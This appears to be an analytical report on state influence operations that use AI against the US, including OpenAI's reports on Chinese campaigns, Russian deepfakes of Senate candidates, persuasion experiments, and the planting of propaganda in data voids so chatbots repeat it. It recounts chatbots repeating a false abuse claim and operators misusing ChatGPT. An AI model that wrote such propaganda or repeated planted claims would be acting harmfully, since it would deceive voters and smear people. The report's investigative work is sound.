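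But OpenAI did not endorse the theory. Ben Nimmo, its lead investigator, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," and said OpenAI saw no signs that the operators had succeeded. The dates support him, because Al Jazeera's *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres* cites a count of at least 36 projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by June 2025, months before the posts that Linvill found.

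Linvill found matching posts in a separate archive, which also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the campaign. He could not check OpenAI's judgement about the Chinese contractor, because it depends on OpenAI's private records. X also blamed China, but it may not be impartial, because its owner, Elon Musk, has data centres to build too.

The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's emphasis. OpenAI covered Uncle Spam, which also failed to find an audience, as one of ten cases in a longer report, but it gave the two campaigns related to its own business a separate report. That report described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI said it was interested in such small campaigns because it thinks they show which messages Chinese operators are testing. It compared them with Spamouflage's attacks on rare earth companies, which also came after a Chinese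 five-year plan made the industry a priority. Supporting a priority industry is a plausible motive, but the main evidence for it is the timing.

Linvill doubts that these campaigns are a serious effort. He told Al Jazeera that China's AI work so far had been "interesting but not effective", and questioned whether a government serious about the data centre debate would use OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it could not determine why the operators had chosen its models.

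### The "cyber special operations" reports

The status reports that OpenAI described in February 2026 suggest a far bigger operation than any of these campaigns. The user who wrote them called the work "cyber special operations" and said that 300 operators in one province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and that other provinces had equivalent teams. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to harassing dissidents' families.

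OpenAI searched the internet for traces of what the user described and found some posts, though its own models did not appear to have generated them.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A campaign against Takaichi launched a set of hashtags | One of the hashtags, in small numbers, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| Teams built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website that exposed over 20 dissidents' personal details | A website with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024 |
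| Operators faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 Voice of America report on the hoax, and an X account posing as his funeral committee |
| Operators filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo and copied his account dozens of times | A restriction on his account and many copies of it, but no record of the complaints |
| 300 operators worked in one province | No confirmation |
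| Teams experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines | No confirmation |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident | No confirmation |
| Operators forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove content | No confirmation |

The hashtag is the strongest match, because it was so rare that an outsider would have been unlikely to know about it. The Jie Lijian match is weaker, since anyone could have read about the hoax in the news. The user's overall account also fits a 2023 case in which the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in America and of hacking into their livestreams.

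The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, as the Russian operators behind Dark Clark did, but some of the figures are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe. The user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. Within days, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi.

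Share counts don't measure the most serious harm, because an operator can frighten one person without a large audience. Most of the targets were critics of the Communist Party, some of them in the United States. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not confirm this, and Li's and Hui's accounts were still active at the end of November 2025. These reports are therefore better evidence of an effort to silence dissidents than of an effort to change American voters' minds.

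### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that sells data analysis to Chinese businesses and government bodies. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be its internal documents. A disgruntled employee had apparently leaked them, according to the New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote about the documents that August. Axios could not independently verify them at the time (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). In September, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages, which Goldstein and Benson present in *The GoLaxy Documents* as an archive anyone can examine.

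According to the documents, GoLaxy had profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. All the members of Congress named in the leak were Republicans, although The New York Times thought it likely that the company collected data on Democrats too. The documents do not show what GoLaxy did with the profiles or how detailed they were, so a profile could be a plan for manipulating someone or little more than a list of their public positions.

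The company's main product was a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro, which was supposed to follow political debates, identify people worth targeting, and produce replies suited to them. Goldstein and Benson concluded that this kind of propaganda was already "operational". The documents describe real campaigns, in which GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while countering opposition to Hong Kong's national security law, and recommended messages for use before Taiwan's 2024 election. But they don't make clear whether GoPro automatically wrote or posted anything in Taiwan, or whether it could do all that the company promised.

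Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, which is early for generative AI. Axios reported that GoLaxy built its personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and that it allegedly used such personas in Hong Kong and Taiwan. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan's election, so GoLaxy can't have used it in those campaigns. An older effort to win support for China's Covid policy used fake Facebook accounts, much as Russian troll farms did, and seems to have had little effect.

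Nobody has shown that GoLaxy ran a campaign in the United States. Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had watched the company for signs of one and had seen none. The documents are good evidence that a Chinese company collected data on American politicians and wanted to sell AI propaganda to the state, but much weaker evidence that the propaganda worked.

GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state are fairly well documented. Defense One (2025) reports that an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) still says only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military. Former US officials went further, saying that American agencies had information confirming its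 work for Chinese intelligence.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. It called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation, and said it mainly used open-source data without "specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That wording doesn't rule out holding such data as part of a larger collection. GoLaxy's own website named the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its founder, which casts doubt on its claim of independence. After The New York Times contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from the site. Goldstein says in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that a whole section on government relationships disappeared.

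### Beijing's denial

When OpenAI published its June 2026 report, the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters it was not familiar with the research. It said China opposed "any groundless attacks or smears" and was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". The embassy did not address the contractor, the accounts or the cartoons. It may not have known about them. If OpenAI is right that the data centre campaign came from a company working for provincial governments, diplomats in Washington would have had no particular reason to hear of it.

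## What did foreign states do with AI in the 2024 and 2026 US elections?

In the 2024 election, Russia and Iran used generative AI mainly for articles and comments, and Russia's best-known fake videos relied on actors. By the 2026 midterms, Russian operators were generating faces and voices too. One of their videos, which falsely accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual assault, got more than 850,000 views in a day, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the claim. US intelligence sources say China and Iran also tried to influence the midterms, but little of what those sources have disclosed concerns AI.

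### The 2024 election

In an election security update from ODNI in September 2024, the US intelligence agencies judged that AI was accelerating influence operations but had not yet transformed them. Russia had generated the most AI content about the election, and Iran had used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites. The agencies thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get past the restrictions in commercial models undetected, build advanced models of their own, and target and distribute the content well. They judged that foreign actors were behind on all three.

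Some of the most widely discussed Russian videos that autumn needed little AI. They came from Storm-1516, a group that Darren Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren spotted in late 2023, when new YouTube channels began posting testimony from supposed whistleblowers about corruption in Ukraine. France's agency for detecting foreign manipulation counted 77 of the group's operations between August 2023 and March 2025, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article on an activist site that doesn't name its writers. Thirty-five targeted Ukraine's leaders, and about 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

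The fakes followed a standard route. A throwaway account, or a stranger paid to pose as a witness, posted the fake. Websites made to look like news outlets then reported it, and Russian state media, embassies and other networks spread it to a wider audience.

In October 2024 Storm-1516 released a video in which a man posing as a former student falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and a former teacher, of sexual abuse. One video promoting the accusation got millions of views, according to *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. Other Storm-1516 videos showed a woman claiming that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots for Trump, and a supposed Haitian immigrant who planned to vote several times. Poynter, a journalism institute,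 reported that these three videos and the one of the supposed student all appear to have used actors. Linvill's team found that the group had a record of hiring West Africans.

AI was more useful for spreading the videos. The hit-and-run story appeared on the website of a San Francisco television station that didn't exist, and some of the other sites that shared the group's videos belonged to CopyCop's network of AI-written local newspapers. But shortly before the election, Linvill told Michigan Public that Storm-1516 was now relying on real people, rather than bots or fake accounts, to spread its videos. The first account to share the video of the supposed Haitian belonged to an American man.

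The evidence that the Russian state supports Storm-1516 is partly indirect. The US Treasury linked the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank, to the GRU, and a year later the British government sanctioned the center for coordinating support for Storm-1516. This connects Storm-1516 to the GRU through an intermediary, but it doesn't show that the GRU ordered any particular video. YAC News, which is hostile to Trump, acknowledges that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and his campaign.

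Iran mostly used AI to produce text. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write long articles and short comments in English and Spanish, some of them about the US and British elections. The articles appeared on five websites. More than a dozen fake personas on X, and one on Instagram, posted the comments. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites under the name Storm-2035, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to Iran.

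The activity continued after the bans. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025) describes the company banning five more accounts, which had generated a small number of tweets and articles. The tweets and articles appeared on accounts and websites linked to Storm-2035 and to an older Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media.

US spy agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, according to people familiar with a classified review cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). The agencies judged Russia's influence campaign the most significant and concluded that it aimed to help Trump and hurt Harris. China had targeted specific races. The finding on interference doesn't mean that the influence campaigns changed no votes, which is much harder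 to establish.

The agencies finished that review in 2025. A public version was due the same year but hadn't appeared by late September 2026. A public review of the 2026 midterms could be equally slow.

### What intelligence sources said about the midterms

In 2024, ODNI and other agencies issued public warnings about foreign threats, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026, according to Matishak, administration officials told congressional staff and lawmakers that they would write two more classified reports before the midterms but issue no further public warnings. Much of what outsiders know about the agencies' views therefore comes from anonymous sources and two Democrats who received classified briefings, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes.

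US agencies had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised another online campaign to amplify divisions among Americans, the New York Times reported on 18 September. Officials told the newspaper that the campaign seemed smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones, according to the summary in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). They also said that Chinese activity had been less visible than Russian or Iranian activity.

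The Washington Post also reported on the intelligence, and Bloomberg gave more detail about each country's aims in October. Its sources said that Russia had been the most aggressive, with China and Iran also active. According to one of them, Russian operators were trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China-backed operators were targeting races that mattered to US-China policy, and Iranian operators were trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. The sources knew of no evidence that anyone was targeting voting infrastructure or vote counts.

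*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that US officials and researchers feared foreign operators could use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere, but that it "wasn't clear" they were doing so. The headline suggests a more central role for AI than the article describes. Most of the intelligence claims don't depend on AI.

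| Claim about the midterms | Who made it | Is it about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The Kremlin authorised a new online campaign | US agencies, in classified assessments that The New York Times described (NV) | No |
| Russia wants to discredit lawmakers who backed Ukraine | One person familiar with US intelligence (Drozdiak) | No |
| China is targeting races that bear on US-China policy | The same person | No |
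| Iran wants to undermine trust in the electoral system | The same person | No |
| There is no evidence of attempts to change vote counts | Bloomberg's sources, and separately Himes and Warner | No |
| A wider range of groups now runs influence campaigns, including Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia | Administration officials (Matishak) | Yes, they credit the spread of AI tools |
| Foreign operators could use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms | US officials and researchers (Drozdiak) | Yes, but as a fear |
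| AI-generated disinformation targeted the Senate candidates James Talarico and Jon Ossoff | Warner (Sellers) | Yes |

Warner and Himes have an obvious interest in telling voters that Russia opposes their party. Himes also says the Russians are "throwing everything out there", including distrust of voting machines, to create a sense of chaos (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The lawmakers' account of Russia fits the classified review of 2024, and independent researchers had already found Russian videos attacking Democratic candidates. But the public can't check what the agencies wrote about AI in their classified assessments, or how confident they were.

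Trump, by contrast, said in a televised address that summer that China had acquired 220 million American voter files, in what "may be the largest compromise of election data in history". Matishak points out that this kind of voter data is publicly accessible in all 50 states. The documents the White House released with the speech matched earlier intelligence assessments and contained nothing new about weaknesses in election systems. James Lindsay notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) that Trump gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election.

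### Fake newscasts and fake celebrities

The clearest evidence of AI in the midterms comes from public videos. In mid-September, a Russian network posted two waves of apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky within a week. Some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. The videos made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates, including accusations of corruption and antisemitism. The targets included Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and candidates in Ohio, North Carolina, Maine, New Hampshire, Alaska, Michigan, Texas and Iowa.

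Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos to Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka. Overload is separate from Storm-1516, which makes a single accusation and supplies a supposed witness. Overload produces cheap clips in bulk, credits them to real news organisations and tags fact-checkers to waste their time. Cheaper video therefore more obviously benefits Overload, which needs a lot of it.

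Another set of videos showed deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. The headline of Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) attributes the campaign to Russia, citing US intelligence. Publicly, though, it was Warner and Himes who described a Russian campaign, in comments to Politico. Their comments are weaker evidence than a published attribution from the agencies, although both men had seen intelligence that outsiders hadn't.

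*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, NPR, 2026) reported that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections. The clearest example was the accusation against Talarico, which was nearly the same story Storm-1516 had told about Walz.

### The Talarico video, hour by hour

Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, taught English at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. In October 2026, an X account using the name of one of his former pupils posted two videos in which a man falsely accused Talarico of assaulting him in 2012.

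The clock times below are in Texas time. The first comes from the post's ID, which on X encodes when it was posted, and the others come from archived web pages.

- **Monday 19 October.** Early voting opens in Texas.
- **Tuesday 20 October, 10:10 a.m.** The account, which someone had created in September, posts the videos. About 15 marketing bots repost them, and then larger political accounts do the same, including one with more than 185,000 followers.
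- **Wednesday 21 October, morning.** NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asks chatbots whether anyone has accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview in Google's search results repeat the false claim.
- **11:54 a.m.** The Internet Archive saves a copy of the post, more than 25 hours after it went up.
- **12:20 to 12:24 p.m.** The fact-checking site Lead Stories runs both videos through an AI detector, which rates them 99.1 and 99.8 per cent likely to be AI-generated.
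- **About 1 p.m.** Lead Stories searches Google News and Yahoo News and finds no reports of the claim from established outlets.
- **By 1:45 p.m.** NewsGuard has published an article calling the video a Russian deepfake.
- **Later on Wednesday, or at an unrecorded hour that day.** The real former pupil tells Lead Stories by phone that the man in the videos isn't him and that Talarico never abused him. Graphika attributes the videos to Storm-1516.
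- **By Thursday 22 October.** X has suspended the account, but other accounts are still sharing the claim.

The former pupil's denial is the best evidence that the videos are fake. He called them "very bad AI" and thought someone had made them from pictures and posts on his Facebook account. AI detectors can be wrong, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) also describes lips that didn't match the sound and a body that hardly moved.

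Graphika had high confidence that Storm-1516 made the videos and thought they were "very likely" deepfakes. Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, also attributed them to the group, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Much of the published case rests on the recycled story and the way it spread. Both are good evidence, but a careful imitator could copy them. The technical detail that became public, X's listing of Romania as the country where the account signed up, is weaker evidence because someone anywhere could have produced that result with a VPN.

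Linvill described the main change since 2024 in an interview with the fact-checker PolitiFact, reposted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026). The group used a paid actor from West Africa against Walz, but against Talarico it generated the likeness of a real person with a social media account. An operator no longer has to find and pay an actor, and voters who look up the accuser will find that he exists and attended the school. But a real person can also answer the phone and deny everything, as this one did within about a day.

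Alethea, a company that analyses online threats, told The New York Times that the videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. Some accounts reported this as 850,000 people, but one person can view a video several times, and the bots that reposted the videos may have added views. Other published totals range from 500,000 to nearly a million, probably because people counted different posts at different times. None of the totals measure how many viewers lived in Texas or believed what they saw.

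### How the chatbots came to repeat it

Jessica Brandt, the former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains the chatbots' mistake in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. When a claim is new, there may be nothing reliable written about it, a gap that researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searches the web will then find the accusation but no rebuttal. The Lead Stories searches support this explanation, because even by early Wednesday afternoon they turned up no coverage of the claim by an established outlet.

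A data void doesn't fully excuse Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation at all. Unrelated citations are worse than none, since most users won't open the links. Google and Microsoft had both announced midterm safeguards in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can lack context. Neither company responded to NewsGuard's questions.

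Brandt thinks chatbots are becoming a new way to distribute propaganda, since they present a claim as an answer rather than as a stranger's post. She also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. It may have reached them by luck. In LLM grooming, operators publish material in bulk so that chatbots will pick it up, but here two videos and some reposts were apparently enough. NewsGuard's test didn't measure how many voters asked chatbots about Talarico that morning, and if few did, the chatbots added little to the damage already done on X.

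### The videos about Ohio and Maine

Storm-1516 then targeted two more Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. According to YAC News, the operators used synthetic voices to dub new words over real local news broadcasts. A one-minute clip with Cleveland's Channel 19 branding claimed that four former staffers had accused Brown of sexual assault. Lead Stories found that the station had aired no such report and that the audio was AI-generated.

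This method requires less AI than the Talarico videos did. Most of the picture is real, and viewers may already trust the presenter. Both stations said the clips were false, as did two former Brown staffers named in one of them. The Associated Press reported that the videos against two of the candidates commonly used real people's names and photographs (carried by MPR News as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). It called the videos "likely" Russian, a more cautious judgement than Graphika's on the Talarico videos.

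### Iran's "Bogus Bylines"

In October 2026, OpenAI described an Iran-origin campaign it called "Bogus Bylines" in the same report that exposed the Russian operation Dark Clark. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to edit nearly 100 articles and pitch them to editors, and real media outlets published them under the names of invented journalists. Drozdiak puts the number of outlets at a dozen.

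This tactic predates generative AI. Brandt notes that in 2016, Russian operators used a false persona to place articles on several real independent news sites. ChatGPT can help with polished English and a professional pitch, which matter a great deal when the first reader is an editor. The tactic also avoids a weakness of Storm-2035, which published its articles on its own websites and so had no existing readership to reach.

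Drozdiak describes the campaign's articles and accompanying social media comments as focused on the Iran war and "in some cases" on US politics, and the outlets were spread around the world. The campaign doesn't closely match the Iranian effort that Bloomberg's intelligence source described, which aimed to undermine faith in American elections. Bogus Bylines is better evidence that Iran uses AI to argue its case abroad than that it used AI against the midterms, though an article about the war could still influence how an American votes.

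## Do these operations reach Americans and change their minds?

Generative AI lets foreign operators publish more, and people who read AI-written propaganda often come to agree with it. But most of the operations investigators have caught reached few Americans, and nobody has shown that a foreign state's AI content changed the result of an American election.

An operation can produce a lot of content that few people see. People who see it may not change their opinions, and those who do may not vote differently. The evidence is much better on how much operations produce and whether their content persuades people than on how many people see it or whether it changes votes.

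### What AI added at DC Weekly

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site in the CopyCop network. The site started using a language model around 20 September 2023, and researchers copied nearly everything it had published before its public exposure that December. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from between April and November 2023.

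Before the operators switched to OpenAI's GPT-3, they copied articles word for word from a few sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. Afterwards, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day ended with a notice that GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News.

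After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. That comparison is fairly cautious, because the researchers used an earlier, busier period as the baseline instead of the two months before the switch, when output had dropped. The site also covered more international news, guns and crime. The operators had previously needed sources that already had the right slant, but a model could add the slant to an ordinary news story. The model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

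To test whether quality suffered, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, taken from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible either way.

This evidence comes from one website, and something else may have changed there in the same week, such as the staff or the budget. The extra articles were also mostly filler. DC Weekly existed to make a dozen or so invented stories look like news, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story, including some members of Congress. More filler may have made the site more convincing, but its influence didn't necessarily grow 2.4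 times along with its output.

### Can AI change people's minds?

AI could write persuasive propaganda before ChatGPT existed. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same subjects, using a survey of 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts and picked the best of three attempts, agreement with GPT-3's version was 52.7 per cent, higher than for the original.

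Those effects are very large, but some of the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Most respondents had probably never thought about this, and they were asked for their opinion right after reading that it was true.

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The conversations moved their preferences by two or three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025),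 in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a chat with the pro-Harris bot, and the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points after a chat with the pro-Trump bot. The shifts were bigger in similar experiments in Canada, at five points for Mark Carney and seven for Pierre Poilievre, perhaps because fewer people had made up their minds about the candidates. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre bot to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell to about 2.5 points.

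The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal Science published. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Several of the details matter for influence operations:

- Conversation beat a written message. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, which implies that the text alone moved people by about seven points. Most known operations post text and don't hold conversations, so the lower figure is the more relevant one.
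- Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. This makes GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians and influencers look less valuable, at least for writing persuasive messages. They could still help an operator choose whom to approach.
- A small open-weight model can persuade well. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several replies would work best, and used it to choose the replies of a small version of Llama. That raised its effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A state would therefore not need continued access to an American company's best model.
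- The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. Persuasion depended largely on how many factual-sounding claims the AI made.

Not every experiment has shown that conversation helps. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic message. Tailoring added little in both studies.

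*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the experiments were about British political issues. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It also raised more money for charity than canvassers from the same firm.

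However, the AI's advantage depended on writing long replies quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A fake American on X or Telegram who answered every message with 300 words in under a second would not fool people for long. An operator who wants a believable persona therefore has to give up most of AI's persuasive advantage over a skilled human, though the AI would still be cheaper and could run many personas at once.

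The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator who wants to influence a vote would do better to act shortly before it or to contact people repeatedly.

### A paid conversation and a passing post

The people in these experiments were paid volunteers who were willing to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine. They discussed one subject at a time, with nobody there to argue the other side, for around nine minutes on average in the 2025 British study and 14 minutes in a typical conversation in 2026. Money doesn't fully explain their attention, because participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

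Someone scrolling past a fake account's post may look at it for two seconds, among posts from friends and news that contradicts it, and may not be American. The fake account does have the advantage that the reader doesn't know a foreign state is behind it, but none of these experiments measured how much that helps.

A rough calculation shows how much a post's effect depends on readers' attention. Suppose a post about a candidate gets 150,000 views, as the most successful Rybar tweet did. If, as a guess, one view in 50 came from an American voter who read it carefully, the post would have 3,000 such readers. If it worked as well as the pro-Harris chatbot, about 60 of them would change their stated vote. If those changes faded as quickly as the preferences in the American experiment, about 20 would remain after a month. However, a short post almost certainly persuades less than a conversation.

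*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is cheaper, but not dramatically so, and according to the paper, a campaign probably couldn't easily get large numbers of people to talk to its chatbot.

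Even persistent operations have had trouble finding real readers. Meta called Doppelganger, a campaign built around fake news outlets, the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017. But Meta's analysts had not seen real users share much on the company's platforms from a set of Doppelganger's outlets, according to CyberScoop.

### Reaching people through chatbots

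Propaganda can also reach Americans through a chatbot they already use. This avoids some of the problems of spreading it through a fake account, because the user has asked a question and is paying attention to the answer.

False claims can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is through training, before the model is released, when it learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. If a false claim appears often enough in that text, the model might learn to repeat it. The second is through live retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question and writes an answer from the pages it finds. An operator can exploit retrieval without influencing the model, and a single page can be enough if the search finds nothing better.

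That is most likely in a data void, which can form during breaking news, as with the Talarico video, or around claims too obscure or strange for journalists to cover. Drozdiak reports that many news organisations block AI companies from collecting their articles. This probably makes the problem worse.

The Pravda network is the main suspected case of LLM grooming, or bulk publishing aimed at chatbots. University of Technology Sydney (2025) cites a count of about 182 web domains in the network, across 74 countries. It also quotes John Dougan, whom Recorded Future links to CopyCop, as saying that his own sites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". It is unclear what that claim means. The figure is close to the result of a well-known audit of the Pravda network, which may be where he got it.

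That audit, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, later criticised the audit for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The study put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, in April 2025.

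*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, later tested models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, Euronews (2026) reports. One claim was that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power plants, and a model from the French company Mistral confirmed it as true, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In October, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) described a test of two models on subjects chosen because mainstream coverage was scarce.

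| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda network claims, from widely debunked to very obscure | 5% of 416 |
| Miller and colleagues | Lurid claims from one fake organisation | 16.6% of 3,000, or nearly 500 |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Pravda network claims | 33% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% of 128 for each model, counting "contested" claims as well as false ones |

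These tests used different models and counted different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in results. None of the figures measures how likely an ordinary user is to get Russian propaganda in an answer.

A chatbot can cite a Russian source without endorsing it. The Insider reports that when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. A reader who wants to know the Russian government's position on peace talks may need such a source. More worryingly, 31 per cent of answers in the Demos test used the false claims without mentioning their source, while 52 per cent refuted them.

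### Grooming or scarcity?

The Misinformation Review study argues that scarce information explains its results better than deliberate grooming. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the models had absorbed Russian material, such citations should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

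This is good evidence that the network had not broadly corrupted the chatbots, at least in English and in the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence that manipulation doesn't matter. An operator who invents a story also creates a shortage of reliable sources on it, because no reputable outlet will have written about something that never happened. The study acknowledges that people can create these data voids on purpose. Even when a chatbot repeats a false claim because reliable sources are scarce, someone may have planted the claim expecting that to happen.

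Intent is harder to show. Drozdiak writes that CASM Technology, which worked on the Demos research, found that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots. *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, agrees that chatbots accepted the stories about one time in six, but objects that the questions were leading and that the report never showed that anyone had tailored the websites to influence AI. The Foundation to Battle Injustice dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it can't have been created to mislead chatbots, though it may have taken on that purpose later.

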